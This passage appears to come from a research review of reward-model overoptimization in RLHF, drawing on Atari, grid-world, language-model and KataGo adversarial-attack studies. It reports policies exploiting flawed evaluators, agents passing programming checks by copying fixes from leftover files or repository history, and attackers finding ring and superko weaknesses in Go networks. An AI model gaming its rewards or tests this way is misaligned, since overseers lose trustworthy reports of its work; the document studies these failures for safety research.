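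How much the actor learns about the critic depends on the training method. Some methods pass gradients through the critic, which show how the score would change if the actor acted slightly differently. The actor can then learn that bluer is better before it has obtained anything bluer. In RLHF, PPO gives the policy only the scores of outputs it has written, so the policy has to produce varied outputs to learn which features score well. The skeptic thought a policy would learn much less about the critic's flaws from rewards alone. The defender thought the source of the gradients made almost no difference to the argument. With either method, a policy can learn to favor blue as long as it sometimes obtains diamonds of different colors.

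The defender's example also assumes that training never reaches the situations the critic misjudges. That is reasonable for counterfeiting, but not for every error in RLHF. The Qwen policies that Wang, Du and colleagues studied often invented details even before reinforcement learning began, so training had plenty of invented details to reinforce without having to reach an unfamiliar situation.

### Whether a limited search leaves out the harmful plans

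The skeptic also questioned whether considering fewer plans would make an agent safe. An agent has to leave out most plans to finish thinking in time, but there is no obvious reason why those should be the misleading ones. A better model of the world helps an agent find bad plans that its evaluator overrates just as much as it helps the agent find good plans.

Suppose that one plan in a thousand is harmful and overrated enough to beat every sound plan. An agent that considers three plans will choose a harmful one about 0.3% of the time, and an agent that considers 5,000 will do so more than 99% of the time. Limiting the search is therefore safer, but it gives up most of the benefit of searching, so the defender needs the agent to have habits that make such plans rarer. If those habits reduced the harmful share to one in a million, the agent could consider 5,000 plans with a risk of only 0.5%.

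Habits can work this way, at least in simple tasks, as MuZero's learned prior did early in training in He and colleagues' Cart Pole experiments. But that prior had learned from similar situations, so its success doesn't show that habits would work this way in new ones, where the skeptic expected most of the trouble.

The defender made a related point with images. A program that freely adjusts an image to please a face classifier may produce something that looks nothing like a face. Suppose the program instead keeps the five highest-scoring images out of 10,000 from a generator trained on real photographs. The defender bet that these would still show faces, because the generator rarely produces anything that would mislead the classifier. The skeptic partly agreed, but pointed out that picking one image from 10,000 applies only about 13 bits of optimization. The method is safe only if finding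 a misleading image takes more than that.

Best-of-n sampling applies the same method to text, and Gao and colleagues found that it eventually lowers true reward. Sampling from an ordinary generator therefore only delays the problem.

However, one commenter noted that people consider few plans and still talk themselves into destructive ideologies, sometimes with nobody trying to deceive them. Turner took this as evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than expected, but considered it beside the main point, which was about agents that deliberately search for the highest evaluation.

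The two sides agreed that one kind of agent would need an evaluator that no input could fool. This agent chooses among whole courses of action, giving each a probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is the evaluator's score and T is a small constant. The defender considered the design impractical because there are too many courses of action to score. The skeptic replied that for some kinds of world model, efficient methods give the same result without scoring each course of action separately.

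This agreement matters for RLHF because the exact solution to the penalized RLHF problem has the same form, except that it also weights each output by its starting probability. If training reached this solution, even the reward model's rarest errors could matter, and by the defender's own reasoning, the reward model would need to have no exploitable errors.

Real training may stop far short of the exact solution. Suppose that ordinary outputs all get the same score, and that one flawed output scores 25β higher but has a starting probability of one in a billion. The exact solution would produce the flawed output about 98.6% of the time, but a million samples from the starting policy would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. If the flaw has no milder versions, the policy will probably never produce it during training. If milder versions are common and also score too high, each update can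 make slightly stronger ones more likely, until the policy reaches the flawed output. The defender's argument is therefore strongest for isolated errors and weakest for errors that grow gradually with some feature, such as length or confidence.

### An observation that would separate the views

The two sides disagree most clearly about how a trained actor will behave in a new situation. To test this, researchers could train one actor with a critic that slightly overrates blue diamonds, which the actor would often obtain in training, and greatly overrates glass, which would never appear in training. They would train a second actor with a critic that had neither error. They would then stop all updates and put both actors in a new environment where mining ordinary diamonds, painting diamonds blue and collecting glass took about equal effort.

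If the two actors behaved alike, the defender would be right that such errors have little effect beyond the situations where the actor met them. If the first actor painted diamonds more often, the skeptic would be right that an actor can learn a small error from its critic and later exploit it on a larger scale. If the first actor also collected more glass, it would have learned something about how the critic judges things the actor had never encountered. That would be hard to explain if the actor had been trained on scores alone, but less surprising if gradients had passed through the critic, so the researchers should run the test with both methods.

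Both actors would also need to know beforehand that paint changes a diamond's color, since otherwise an actor might fail to paint only because it didn't know this. The updates would have to stay off during the test, because an actor that was still learning could discover the critic's errors, as a new policy can when it trains against an old reward model. Its behavior would then no longer show what it had learned before the test.

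## Whether it matters who optimizes or whether the evaluator keeps learning

Several groups have trained a new policy against an old reward model, and the new policy often fails. Possible reasons are that the reward model learned from a different policy's behavior, that it has stopped learning, and that its labels may have been judgments.

### What each explanation predicts

AlphaZero's value output learns from games played by its own policy, keeps learning during training, and uses real game results as labels. If only one of these features protects AlphaZero, changing the others should make little difference.

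| Explanation | What should be safe | What should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer is the evaluator's own policy | The original policy, even if the evaluator is frozen | A new policy, even if the evaluator keeps learning |
| The evaluator keeps learning | Any policy, as long as the evaluator learns from its behavior | Any policy that trains long enough against a frozen evaluator |
| The labels are real outcomes | Any policy, if the evaluator learned from results | Any policy, if the evaluator learned from judgments |

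The features may also work only in combination. Continued learning might help only when the new labels are correct, for example.

### New policies against frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues used nine Atari games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q*bert and Seaquest. In their usual procedure, the reward model learns alongside the agent. After every 100,000 steps of play, a simulated labeler uses the true game score to compare pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The reward model then trains on all the comparisons so far. A full run has 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons.

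The researchers then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, their predicted reward rose steeply while their game scores fell, so they were exploiting the reward model's errors, not just failing to learn.

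Some of these errors were probably in the timing of rewards, since the reward models matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. An agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gives reward for approaching a treasure as well as for collecting it, an agent could earn more by approaching it repeatedly.

Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. When the reward model kept learning, its predicted reward sometimes rose while the game score dropped, especially with noisy labels. These drops were temporary, since new comparisons can mark an exploit as bad as soon as it becomes common.

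The simulated labels followed the true score in both conditions, so accurate labels did not prevent the failure with frozen reward models. But the experiment can't separate the other two explanations, because it replaced the agent and stopped updating the reward model at the same time.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied when newcomers fail. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running fast without using too much force. They varied how long the first agent practiced while the reward model was learning, up to eight million steps in total, but always collected 2,000 comparisons. For each amount of practice, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five newcomers on each finished reward model. More practice raised the first agent's true return and lowered the newcomers'.

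Every newcomer trained against a frozen reward model with the same learning algorithm as the first agent, so neither freezing nor ability explains why some did worse than others. McKinney and colleagues suspect the comparison data. Most of the clips from a run with eight million steps of practice showed good running, while those from a run with one million were spread much more evenly from bad to good. A reward model trained on few clips of bad running may guide a beginner poorly. The first agent's success can therefore hide that its reward model has become less useful to any other agent.

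McKinney and colleagues also built a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely leaves that room, so the reward model gets few comparisons from the outer room and its scores there are nearly arbitrary. When new agents trained on a single reward model, some did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and ended with true returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the corresponding first agent. Averaging barely changed the first agent's performance.

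A calculation shows why averaging could have this effect. Suppose the inner room is worth 10 points per step, and a reward model's scores for 200 unfamiliar cells are independent errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest score will be about 13.7 on average, which is enough to draw a newcomer out of the inner room. If the scores of five such models with independent errors are averaged for each cell, the highest will be about 6.1, which is less than the inner room is worth. Averaging would not help if all five models made the same mistake.

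New policies trained against a frozen reward function don't always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects hand-written reward functions that led to bad behavior. One of them rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, so the cars blocked a highway on-ramp to keep other vehicles from merging. The paper learns a correction to each function from simulated preferences, freezes the result, and trains new policies from different random seeds. These policies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions.

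Longer training did no harm in the traffic task and improved the results in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, however, performance got worse once training went far beyond the number of steps used during the repair. The evidence is limited to three seeds per task, but it shows that a new policy and a frozen reward function are not enough to cause failure, and that the length of the optimization also matters. The hand-written part of each reward function may also have helped by giving sensible scores in situations that the comparisons did not cover.

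However, a new policy's success does not prove that the evaluator is accurate. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a reward model trained on a grid task where the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, and the reward model had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal was visible. In a new version with two goals, the model gave about 0 for reaching either goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. These scores were wrong, but they ranked reaching a goal above everything else, so new policies learned the task almost as well as with the true reward. If the grid had contained an object that made all the goals disappear, policies trained with the same reward model would have learned to seek out that object.

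### Policies that start where the evaluator's data came from

These experiments are an imperfect guide to RLHF because newcomers typically start from random behavior, while an RLHF policy starts close to the reward model's training data.

A new agent can fail in two ways. If the reward model guides beginners poorly, the agent may never find good behavior, and its predicted reward should stay low too. The agent may instead find behavior that the reward model overrates, and then its predicted reward should be high. Only the second failure resembles overoptimization in RLHF. The new Atari agents failed this way, since their predicted reward rose as their scores fell. McKinney and colleagues' explanation for HalfCheetah is closer to poor guidance, so that result may be less relevant to RLHF.

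The starting point cannot explain the failures in the two-room task. McKinney and colleagues calculated the newcomer's near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training it step by step, so the result does not depend on where a policy starts. But this makes the newcomer a much stronger optimizer than a typical RLHF policy, which may never reach the outer room.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a more informative test, in which the reward model stops learning after an initial phase but the original policy keeps training. Freezing the reward model worked when the early data had already captured the true reward. In Absent Supervisor, a small task where the early data had not captured it, the agent exploited the reward model and its performance collapsed. In one seed of a different experiment, the policy also drove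 its predicted return far above any return it could have achieved.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) combined a frozen evaluator with AlphaZero's other two features. The policy was a language model with 3 billion parameters that played ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy attempted tasks 10,000 times, and the evaluator learned from the results to predict, for each action, how often attempts that included it succeeded. The evaluator's labels were therefore real outcomes of the policy's own behavior, and optimization started from the same policy that had produced the data.

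With the evaluator frozen, the policy improved at first, but after 400 training steps its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the score the evaluator gave it kept rising. The game's test sets have fewer than 140 tasks each, so the drop may amount to only about 16 tasks, but this pattern is typical of overoptimization. When Choudhury retrained the evaluator on new attempts, the policy could improve further. This is strong evidence that using real outcomes and a policy's own data does not prevent overoptimization for long if the evaluator stops learning.

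Choudhury also trained several evaluators on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when the policy began to exploit one evaluator, but all the scores kept rising. The averaging that worked in the two-room grid may therefore fail when the evaluators share their errors.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen evaluator with a changing one on mathematics problems, without using labels. The score measures the model's confidence as the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's prediction, averaged over the tokens in the answer. In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model supplied the score. Around step 100, the policy learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. In the other run, the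 current policy scored its own answers, so the evaluator changed with every update, and training remained stable.

The policy exploited the frozen copy even though the two started with the same weights. Letting the evaluator keep changing delayed the failure but did not prevent it. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with the changing score and found that accuracy rose early and later declined in all of them. In the runs they report for two of the models, accuracy on validation problems eventually fell to zero while confidence kept rising.

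This makes sense because nothing in the method corrects the evaluator. The policy and evaluator are the same network, so if the policy becomes confident in a wrong answer, the evaluator does too. AlphaZero also uses one network for both jobs, but lost games correct it.

An evaluator can also improve without new labels, by making better use of existing ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes retraining the reward model on the original comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current policy is likely to write. This makes the reward model more accurate on the policy's current answers and leads to a higher final reward than standard RLHF. But reweighting can do little if the policy now writes answers unlike any in the original data.

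### An agent that learns only from another agent's data

In AlphaZero's training, continued learning and learning from one's own behavior always go together. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by training Atari agents in pairs. Each agent had a network that predicted the future score after each possible action, and when playing, it normally chose the action with the highest prediction. The active agent played the game to generate the training data. The passive agent trained on the same data in the same order but played only in separate tests.

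The passive agent usually failed to learn the game, even though the active agent had learned it from the same data. Across 57 games, the two agents' networks came to rate different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average. Their predictions were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but less similar for the others.

Ostrovski and colleagues then tried several changes, most of them on four games.

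| Change to the passive agent's training | Result |
|---|---|
| Training targets from the active agent's network | The gap between the agents shrank only slightly |
| More updates on the same data | The passive agent did worse |
| Same weights as the active agent at the start, which then stopped learning but kept playing | The passive agent's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games |
| The same arrangement, with real future scores as labels | The passive agent's performance collapsed just as badly |
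| 10–20% of the data from its own play | The gap shrank substantially |
| 50% of the data from its own play | The gap disappeared |

The run with real future scores is the most relevant here. The passive agent's policy and evaluator were the same network, which started with the weights of the agent that produced the data and kept learning from real outcomes. On the simplest reading of any of the three explanations, this run should have been safe.

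The passive agent failed because its training data never included the results of acting on its own errors. Its predictions became accurate for common actions but were sometimes far too high for rare ones. One such error is enough to mislead an agent that always picks the action with the highest prediction. The active agent would have tried the overrated action, received a low score and corrected the prediction, but the passive agent kept training on another agent's games, which rarely included that action.

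Continued learning therefore helps mainly when the evaluator learns from what the current policy does. Who optimizes the policy matters indirectly, because the policy determines which errors show up in the data. MuZero's learned simulation was less accurate on unfamiliar policies.

The passive agents were probably more fragile than a game engine or an RLHF policy would be, because they had no policy prior to steer them away from rare actions and no KL penalty to keep them near the data. The gap was smaller for wider networks in simple control tasks, so results from 2021 may overstate the problem for much larger models.

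### What real outcomes add

If a policy learns a trick that makes bad work look good, a person may label the work as good, and further training on such labels will reinforce the trick. Training on real outcomes avoids this problem. For example, the result of a Go game is correct however strange the moves were.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the Atari experiments with human labelers while the reward model kept learning, which allows a fairly direct comparison. In most games the results were similar to those with simulated labels. Human labels gave better results only in Beamrider and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which the game's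 score does not, and the agent became passive.

Only some of this difference comes from how people judge. The labelers also made random mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The experiment also defined the true reward as the game score, although someone might reasonably want an agent that avoids dying.

Continued learning can be harmful when the labels are wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* had to stop the reward model from learning in its frozen-evaluator test because the tasks gave agents extra reward for misbehaving. If the reward model had kept learning from those rewards with no check on its data, it would have learned to reward the misbehavior too.

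Training on real outcomes still leaves an evaluator plenty of room for error. KataGo's value network learned from real game results and still overrated its ring-shaped groups of stones. An outcome also gives little information about which steps of a long answer were good. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes evaluators that learn only whether whole answers are correct but then score unfinished ones, which they were not directly trained to do. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adding up such step scores can compound their errors and let a policy exploit steps that score too high.

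The survey also describes PRIME, whose training loop is close to AlphaZero's. PRIME trains a policy and a step-by-step evaluator together. The policy writes answers, a check determines whether they are correct, and the evaluator learns from the results. The policy's training signal combines the evaluator's step scores with the results of the check, so a wrong answer that the evaluator scores highly still doesn't get the reward for being correct.

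Outcome labels are not always necessary, at least for limited training. Lu and colleagues changed the confidence score so that an answer earns reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same problem when compared across several confidence levels. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, two of their three models were more accurate than versions trained on correct answers (39.2% against 36.1%, and 45.3% against 43.8%), while the third was less accurate (26.2% against 27.6%). This method makes better use of the model's existing knowledge, but it cannot detect when a widely shared belief is wrong.

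### How far checkable answers have replaced reward models

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs no learned reward model, and Zhao and colleagues credit it with improving the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1. Checking a math solution requires only a correct answer to compare it with, but checking code requires thorough tests and an environment to run them in. Zhao and colleagues think the method is largely limited to areas where developers can provide such checks, which leaves out much of what people ask language models to do.

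Learned reward models therefore remained in use in 2025 and 2026, but researchers increasingly trained them together with the policy, a general shift that *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes. *Cooper* (2025) combines the two approaches by giving the reward model a reference answer to compare with the policy's, and it updates both models at every training step.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that methods without a reward model were not competitive in its experiments with simulated preferences. Its own method alternates between updating the reward model and the policy. Earlier methods that also learned from new preferences during training did well at first but then collapsed, so continued learning was not enough to keep training stable.

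Checkable rewards also have weaknesses. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained language-model agents on programming and other tasks, and some agents passed without solving the problem. They copied correct code from leftover files or, in one benchmark, retrieved the fix from the repository's version history. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of programming tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Training on those rewards would have made copying more common.

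The checks in these cases were accurate, since the copied code did pass. In Go, the goal is to win under the rules, but an agent that passes a test with copied code hasn't shown that it can write a working program. *Maco-RL* removed the leaks and protected the test files. Some tasks also used a language model as a grader, which was too lenient about invalid tool calls and contributed to repeated collapses in reward. After *Maco-RL* added stricter checks, shortened the attempts and gave malformed calls no reward, training stayed stable for the next 100 steps.

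## Whether retraining the evaluator on its failures closes the gap

Retraining can correct an evaluator's error once the training data includes examples of it, but it helps much less if the correction doesn't extend to similar errors. Go is a good test of this because the rules determine who won each game, so the training labels are correct, and because KataGo's developer began retraining on the ring positions within months of the attack.

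### Starting self-play games from rings

Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as Go players found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged. KataGo plays both sides of these games, so its value network learns from the results whether such rings survive.

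Retraining worked against the original attacker. A KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat that attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the attack project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The older network had lost every game under the same conditions.

The researchers then trained their attacker further against retrained networks, using another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute of the original attack. The attacker then won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

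*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on two later networks that had trained on ring positions for longer. Both attacks started from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on ring positions | Further training for the attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% at 4,096 visits |
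| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the second attack to the training data. That attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December 2023 network to 3% against the May 2024 one. But the third attack, which builds larger and longer rings, beat the May 2024 network after about a quarter as much further training.

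The drop in compute needed for an attack does not mean that retraining made KataGo easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the second attack was slow because it had a long training schedule and happened to settle on a narrow pattern that was hard to improve. The third attacker also beat the December 2023 network more often than the second did, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. Still, there is no sign that the extra months of retraining increased the compute needed for a new attack.

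People could learn the new attacks too. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine copied both attacks against the December 2023 network. The second attack failed more than 20 times before it worked at 512 visits. The third worked at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original attacker saved before it had learned to capture rings. After 1,697 GPU-days of further training, it exploited a different weakness and won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, although the network is already superhuman at 64. Training the attacker, including the early version, took 6% as much compute as training the network.

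The attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo could normally take one stone back at once, but superko forbids this, and the attacker uses the time to save a group that should have died. By move 24 of one game on the project's website, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It plays several harmless moves of this kind, then two damaging ones at moves 344 and 366, and loses by 10.5 points.

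KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the study, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions for these positions do not change when the superko setting does. The developer's best guess is that the network overgeneralizes, because the same shape often appears in ordinary games, where it is harmless, and superko almost never affects the result. Plenty of data on similar positions can therefore make an error worse if nearly all of it supports a pattern that has a rare exception.

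Search corrects this error more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings, because the damage appears within two or three moves. Pelrine successfully copied the gift attack only against KataGo without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

The developer also added positions from the gift attack to the training data in February 2024, and the May 2024 network lost none of 200 games to the gift attacker at 512 visits. The retraining may have fully fixed this weakness, but the attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the new network started out capturing rings, so it was unlikely to find a new version of the gift attack.

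### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developer responded to attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the undefended network and the original attacker. In each round, they trained the network against the latest attacker until the network's win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new network.

The network played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so about 10% of its training data came from the attack. In preliminary tests, a share of at least 20% often weakened its ordinary play, and a share of 5% or less slowed the repair.

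During each repair, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also kept beating all the earlier attackers, probably because games from every round stayed in its training data. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much.

The retrained network rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against the attacker it had just trained on, and without search it was vulnerable after every round of retraining. This suggests that retrained reward models could also remain vulnerable, since they usually score an output without search.

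Tseng and colleagues tested the final network against three attackers: one that had taken part in all nine rounds, and two that had never played against the intermediate networks.

| Attacker | Starting point | Further training | Win rate against the final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | Eighth-round attacker | 1,005 GPU-days | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| "Atari" attacker | Early version that did not capture rings | 1,237 GPU-days | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
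| "Stall" attacker | Original ring attacker | 211 GPU-days | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

All three opponents won by capturing rings, including the one that had not started with that strategy. That opponent leaves many of its own stones in atari (open to immediate capture), and KataGo loses the ring by connecting two parts of it instead of capturing one of those stones.

The ninth-round attacker's reported compute is 26% of the final network's, but both totals include the compute spent on earlier attackers. The last attack on its own took less than 4% as much compute as the network. But an outsider could not have started from the eighth-round attacker, and the two attackers without that history almost never beat the network at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds may therefore protect the network from an attacker with a moderate compute budget when it searches deeply.

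Tseng and colleagues are cautious about this because progress in attack training is hard to predict. The original attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep searches. The two weaker attackers had stopped improving, but one of them might have made a similar jump with more training.

The defense also made the network somewhat weaker, though both versions are far stronger than any human. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended network won 66% of its games against the final defended one, a lead of about 107 Elo points.

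### Changing the network

Retraining might fail because a convolutional network has trouble recognizing rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this with the program mentioned earlier that uses a vision transformer, a network that relates every small patch of the board to every other.

Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, a setting at which the program is probably superhuman. The same attacker also beat a convolutional network trained in a similar way for comparison, so the attack does not depend on the transformer. Both programs became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got stronger.

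Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely cause. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would help.

Networks that alternate convolutional and transformer layers have shown some promise. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), such a network had a squared error of 1.07 on ring positions, compared with 2.58 for a purely convolutional network. In 24 games supplied by the original attack's creators, it cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%.

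This is weaker evidence than a new attack would provide. The two networks were trained on a million human games rather than self-play, and the test used games from an existing attacker. If the error is on the usual scale from −1 to +1, a network that predicted a draw in every position would have an error of 1, so the mixed network was still poor at predicting the winner.

### Why each repair covers so little

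To a person, the ring attacks are all much the same. An amateur can defend against most of them by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring is captured, and Tseng and colleagues think that anyone who can beat one of the nine attackers could almost certainly beat them all. The networks did not generalize this way, and a different shape inside the ring was often enough to make the attack work again.

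In the same comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in how many liberties each group has, in whether the group inside is alive, and in several other ways that affect who wins the fight. Self-play covers the corresponding fights between ordinary groups fairly well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. An attacker ends up exploiting one or two of the many remaining errors, more or less by chance.

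Suppose rings differ in ten yes-or-no features, each of the 1,024 combinations needs its own repair, and each repair takes about 600 GPU-days, the average for a round of attack and defense. Fixing them all would take about 610,000 GPU-days, 28 times the compute used to train the undefended network. This estimate is too high, because a repair probably helps with similar rings too. But it shows why correcting one example at a time can fail even when each correction takes little compute.

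Seeding positions seems to work better when there are fewer variations. KataGo also trains on hand-made positions from the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern in one corner of the board that Go programs used to misplay. The transformer program did not train on such positions, and it lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after falling behind in that pattern. *Vision transformer* reports that the program won the rematch, in which Li had agreed to avoid the pattern.

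Changing a rule can remove a whole class of errors. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging many games out to the 900-move limit. The training program scored these games on the unfinished board, so the attacker could have learned to stall in positions that looked won but would be lost if play continued. The researchers began counting every such game as a loss, and the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. A larger penalty cut it to 0%. This fix worked in any position because the researchers could say exactly what they wanted to prevent, but nobody has found an equally simple rule for judging rings.

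### KataGo's networks since 2024

KataGo has become much stronger since these attacks. According to its developers' training website, a new series of larger networks began in May 2024, and another large network, added in April 2026, became the strongest with a reliable rating. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger series, which would have required changes to their software.

No one seems to have published results from training an attacker against any of the networks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how well those networks would hold up. Greater strength is not much evidence either way, because the networks that lost to the earlier attacks were already superhuman.

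In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, since the network will still misjudge some combinations of a large ring and unusual surroundings. The network seems to need examples of nearly every variation, while people can often grasp the idea from a few.

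The newest networks are transformers. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the release notes for a May version, lists experimental support for training them, and the project has since released some. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that they misread complicated fights less often and run at about the same speed. That report is about ordinary games. The earlier transformer program was vulnerable to ring attacks, so the design alone does not prevent them.

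### The same test on reward models

In RLHF, the equivalent repair is to collect new preferences on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them, as Bai and colleagues did at Anthropic in 2022. The closest parallel to the Go record is the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, whose reward models received about 500 rounds of new comparisons, averaging 14 per round. Exploitation persisted only when new agents trained against the frozen reward models.

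In both records, many rounds of correction made the evaluator reliable against the optimizer that had supplied its data, but a new optimizer could still find errors.

This matters more for KataGo than for a reward model, because KataGo has to play opponents that train after its last update, while a reward model only has to resist exploitation until its policy finishes training. So RLHF with regular retraining is more like the nine repairs, which were quick and took little compute, than like the attacks that followed them. If developers then freeze the reward model and reuse it to train another policy, the attacks are the better comparison.

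Results from language models are less consistent. Retraining the evaluator helped Choudhury's text-game policy, but the earlier methods in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* collapsed even with fresh preference data. Reward models can also still give some gibberish high scores after retraining.

Developers could also attack the reward model by training a policy to find outputs it overrates, then adding those outputs to the comparisons with correct labels. The Go experiments suggest that most of the effort would go into finding the errors. They also suggest that too many such examples could make the reward model less accurate on ordinary outputs, just as too many attack games weakened the Go network.

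### Whether labels can keep up

The result of a finished Go game provides a label for retraining the evaluator without human judgment, but in RLHF someone has to notice the reward model's flaw before the policy learns to rely on it.

In the earlier example, a flaw starts in one output in a thousand, and its odds grow by a factor of 1.2 at each update. If people compared 500 pairs of new outputs after every ten updates, they would see about 6 flawed outputs in the first batch and 37 in the second, which is still less than 4% of the outputs. The flaw would not reach half of all outputs until update 38, so the labelers have a good chance of correcting it in time. If the odds doubled at each update instead, about half of all outputs would already have the flaw when people compared the first batch. Developers can compensate by labeling more often or training the policy more slowly.

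More labels do not help if people prefer the flawed output. Suppose they choose it over a good one 60% of the time because it sounds more confident. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model should score the flawed output higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and extra comparisons only make that estimate more precise. If people choose the flawed output only 5% of the time, it should score about 2.9 points lower, and retraining will discourage it.

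How much retraining can help therefore depends on the type of error. People can easily see that an answer is gibberish or far too long, so fresh comparisons should correct those errors. Invented details about a book or a law are harder to correct, because labelers have to check the facts. The Go experiments cannot show how serious this problem is, because every label in them was correct.

An error that grows with a single feature, such as length, may also be easier to fix than the misjudged rings in Go. Once the reward model learns that very long answers are no better than moderately long ones, it will probably apply this to most topics. Errors that depend on a particular combination of features are more likely to need separate training examples, as they did in Go.

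### Whether a higher attack cost is enough

None of Tseng and colleagues' three defenses withstood a newly trained attacker, even though Go has correct labels, a limited set of moves and programs far stronger than any human, and the researchers knew in advance which weakness to repair. They therefore think attackers have the advantage, and they expect more open-ended tasks to be even harder to defend. The successful attack on the May 2024 network that needed the least compute supports this view, since its further training took less than 1% of the compute used to train that network.

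An imperfect defense can still be useful. The repeated rounds of training nearly stopped two new attackers at 4,096 visits, and every attack that the researchers held fixed took little retraining to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if someone finds a faster way to produce them. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

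KataGo has a limited feature somewhat like the last proposal. Since October 2025, users have been able to switch on an experimental cache that stores what a search discovers. If KataGo finds a strong move it had overlooked, it is much more likely to find the move again when the user returns to an earlier position. The cache can stop KataGo from repeating a mistake within the same analysis, but it does not change the network.

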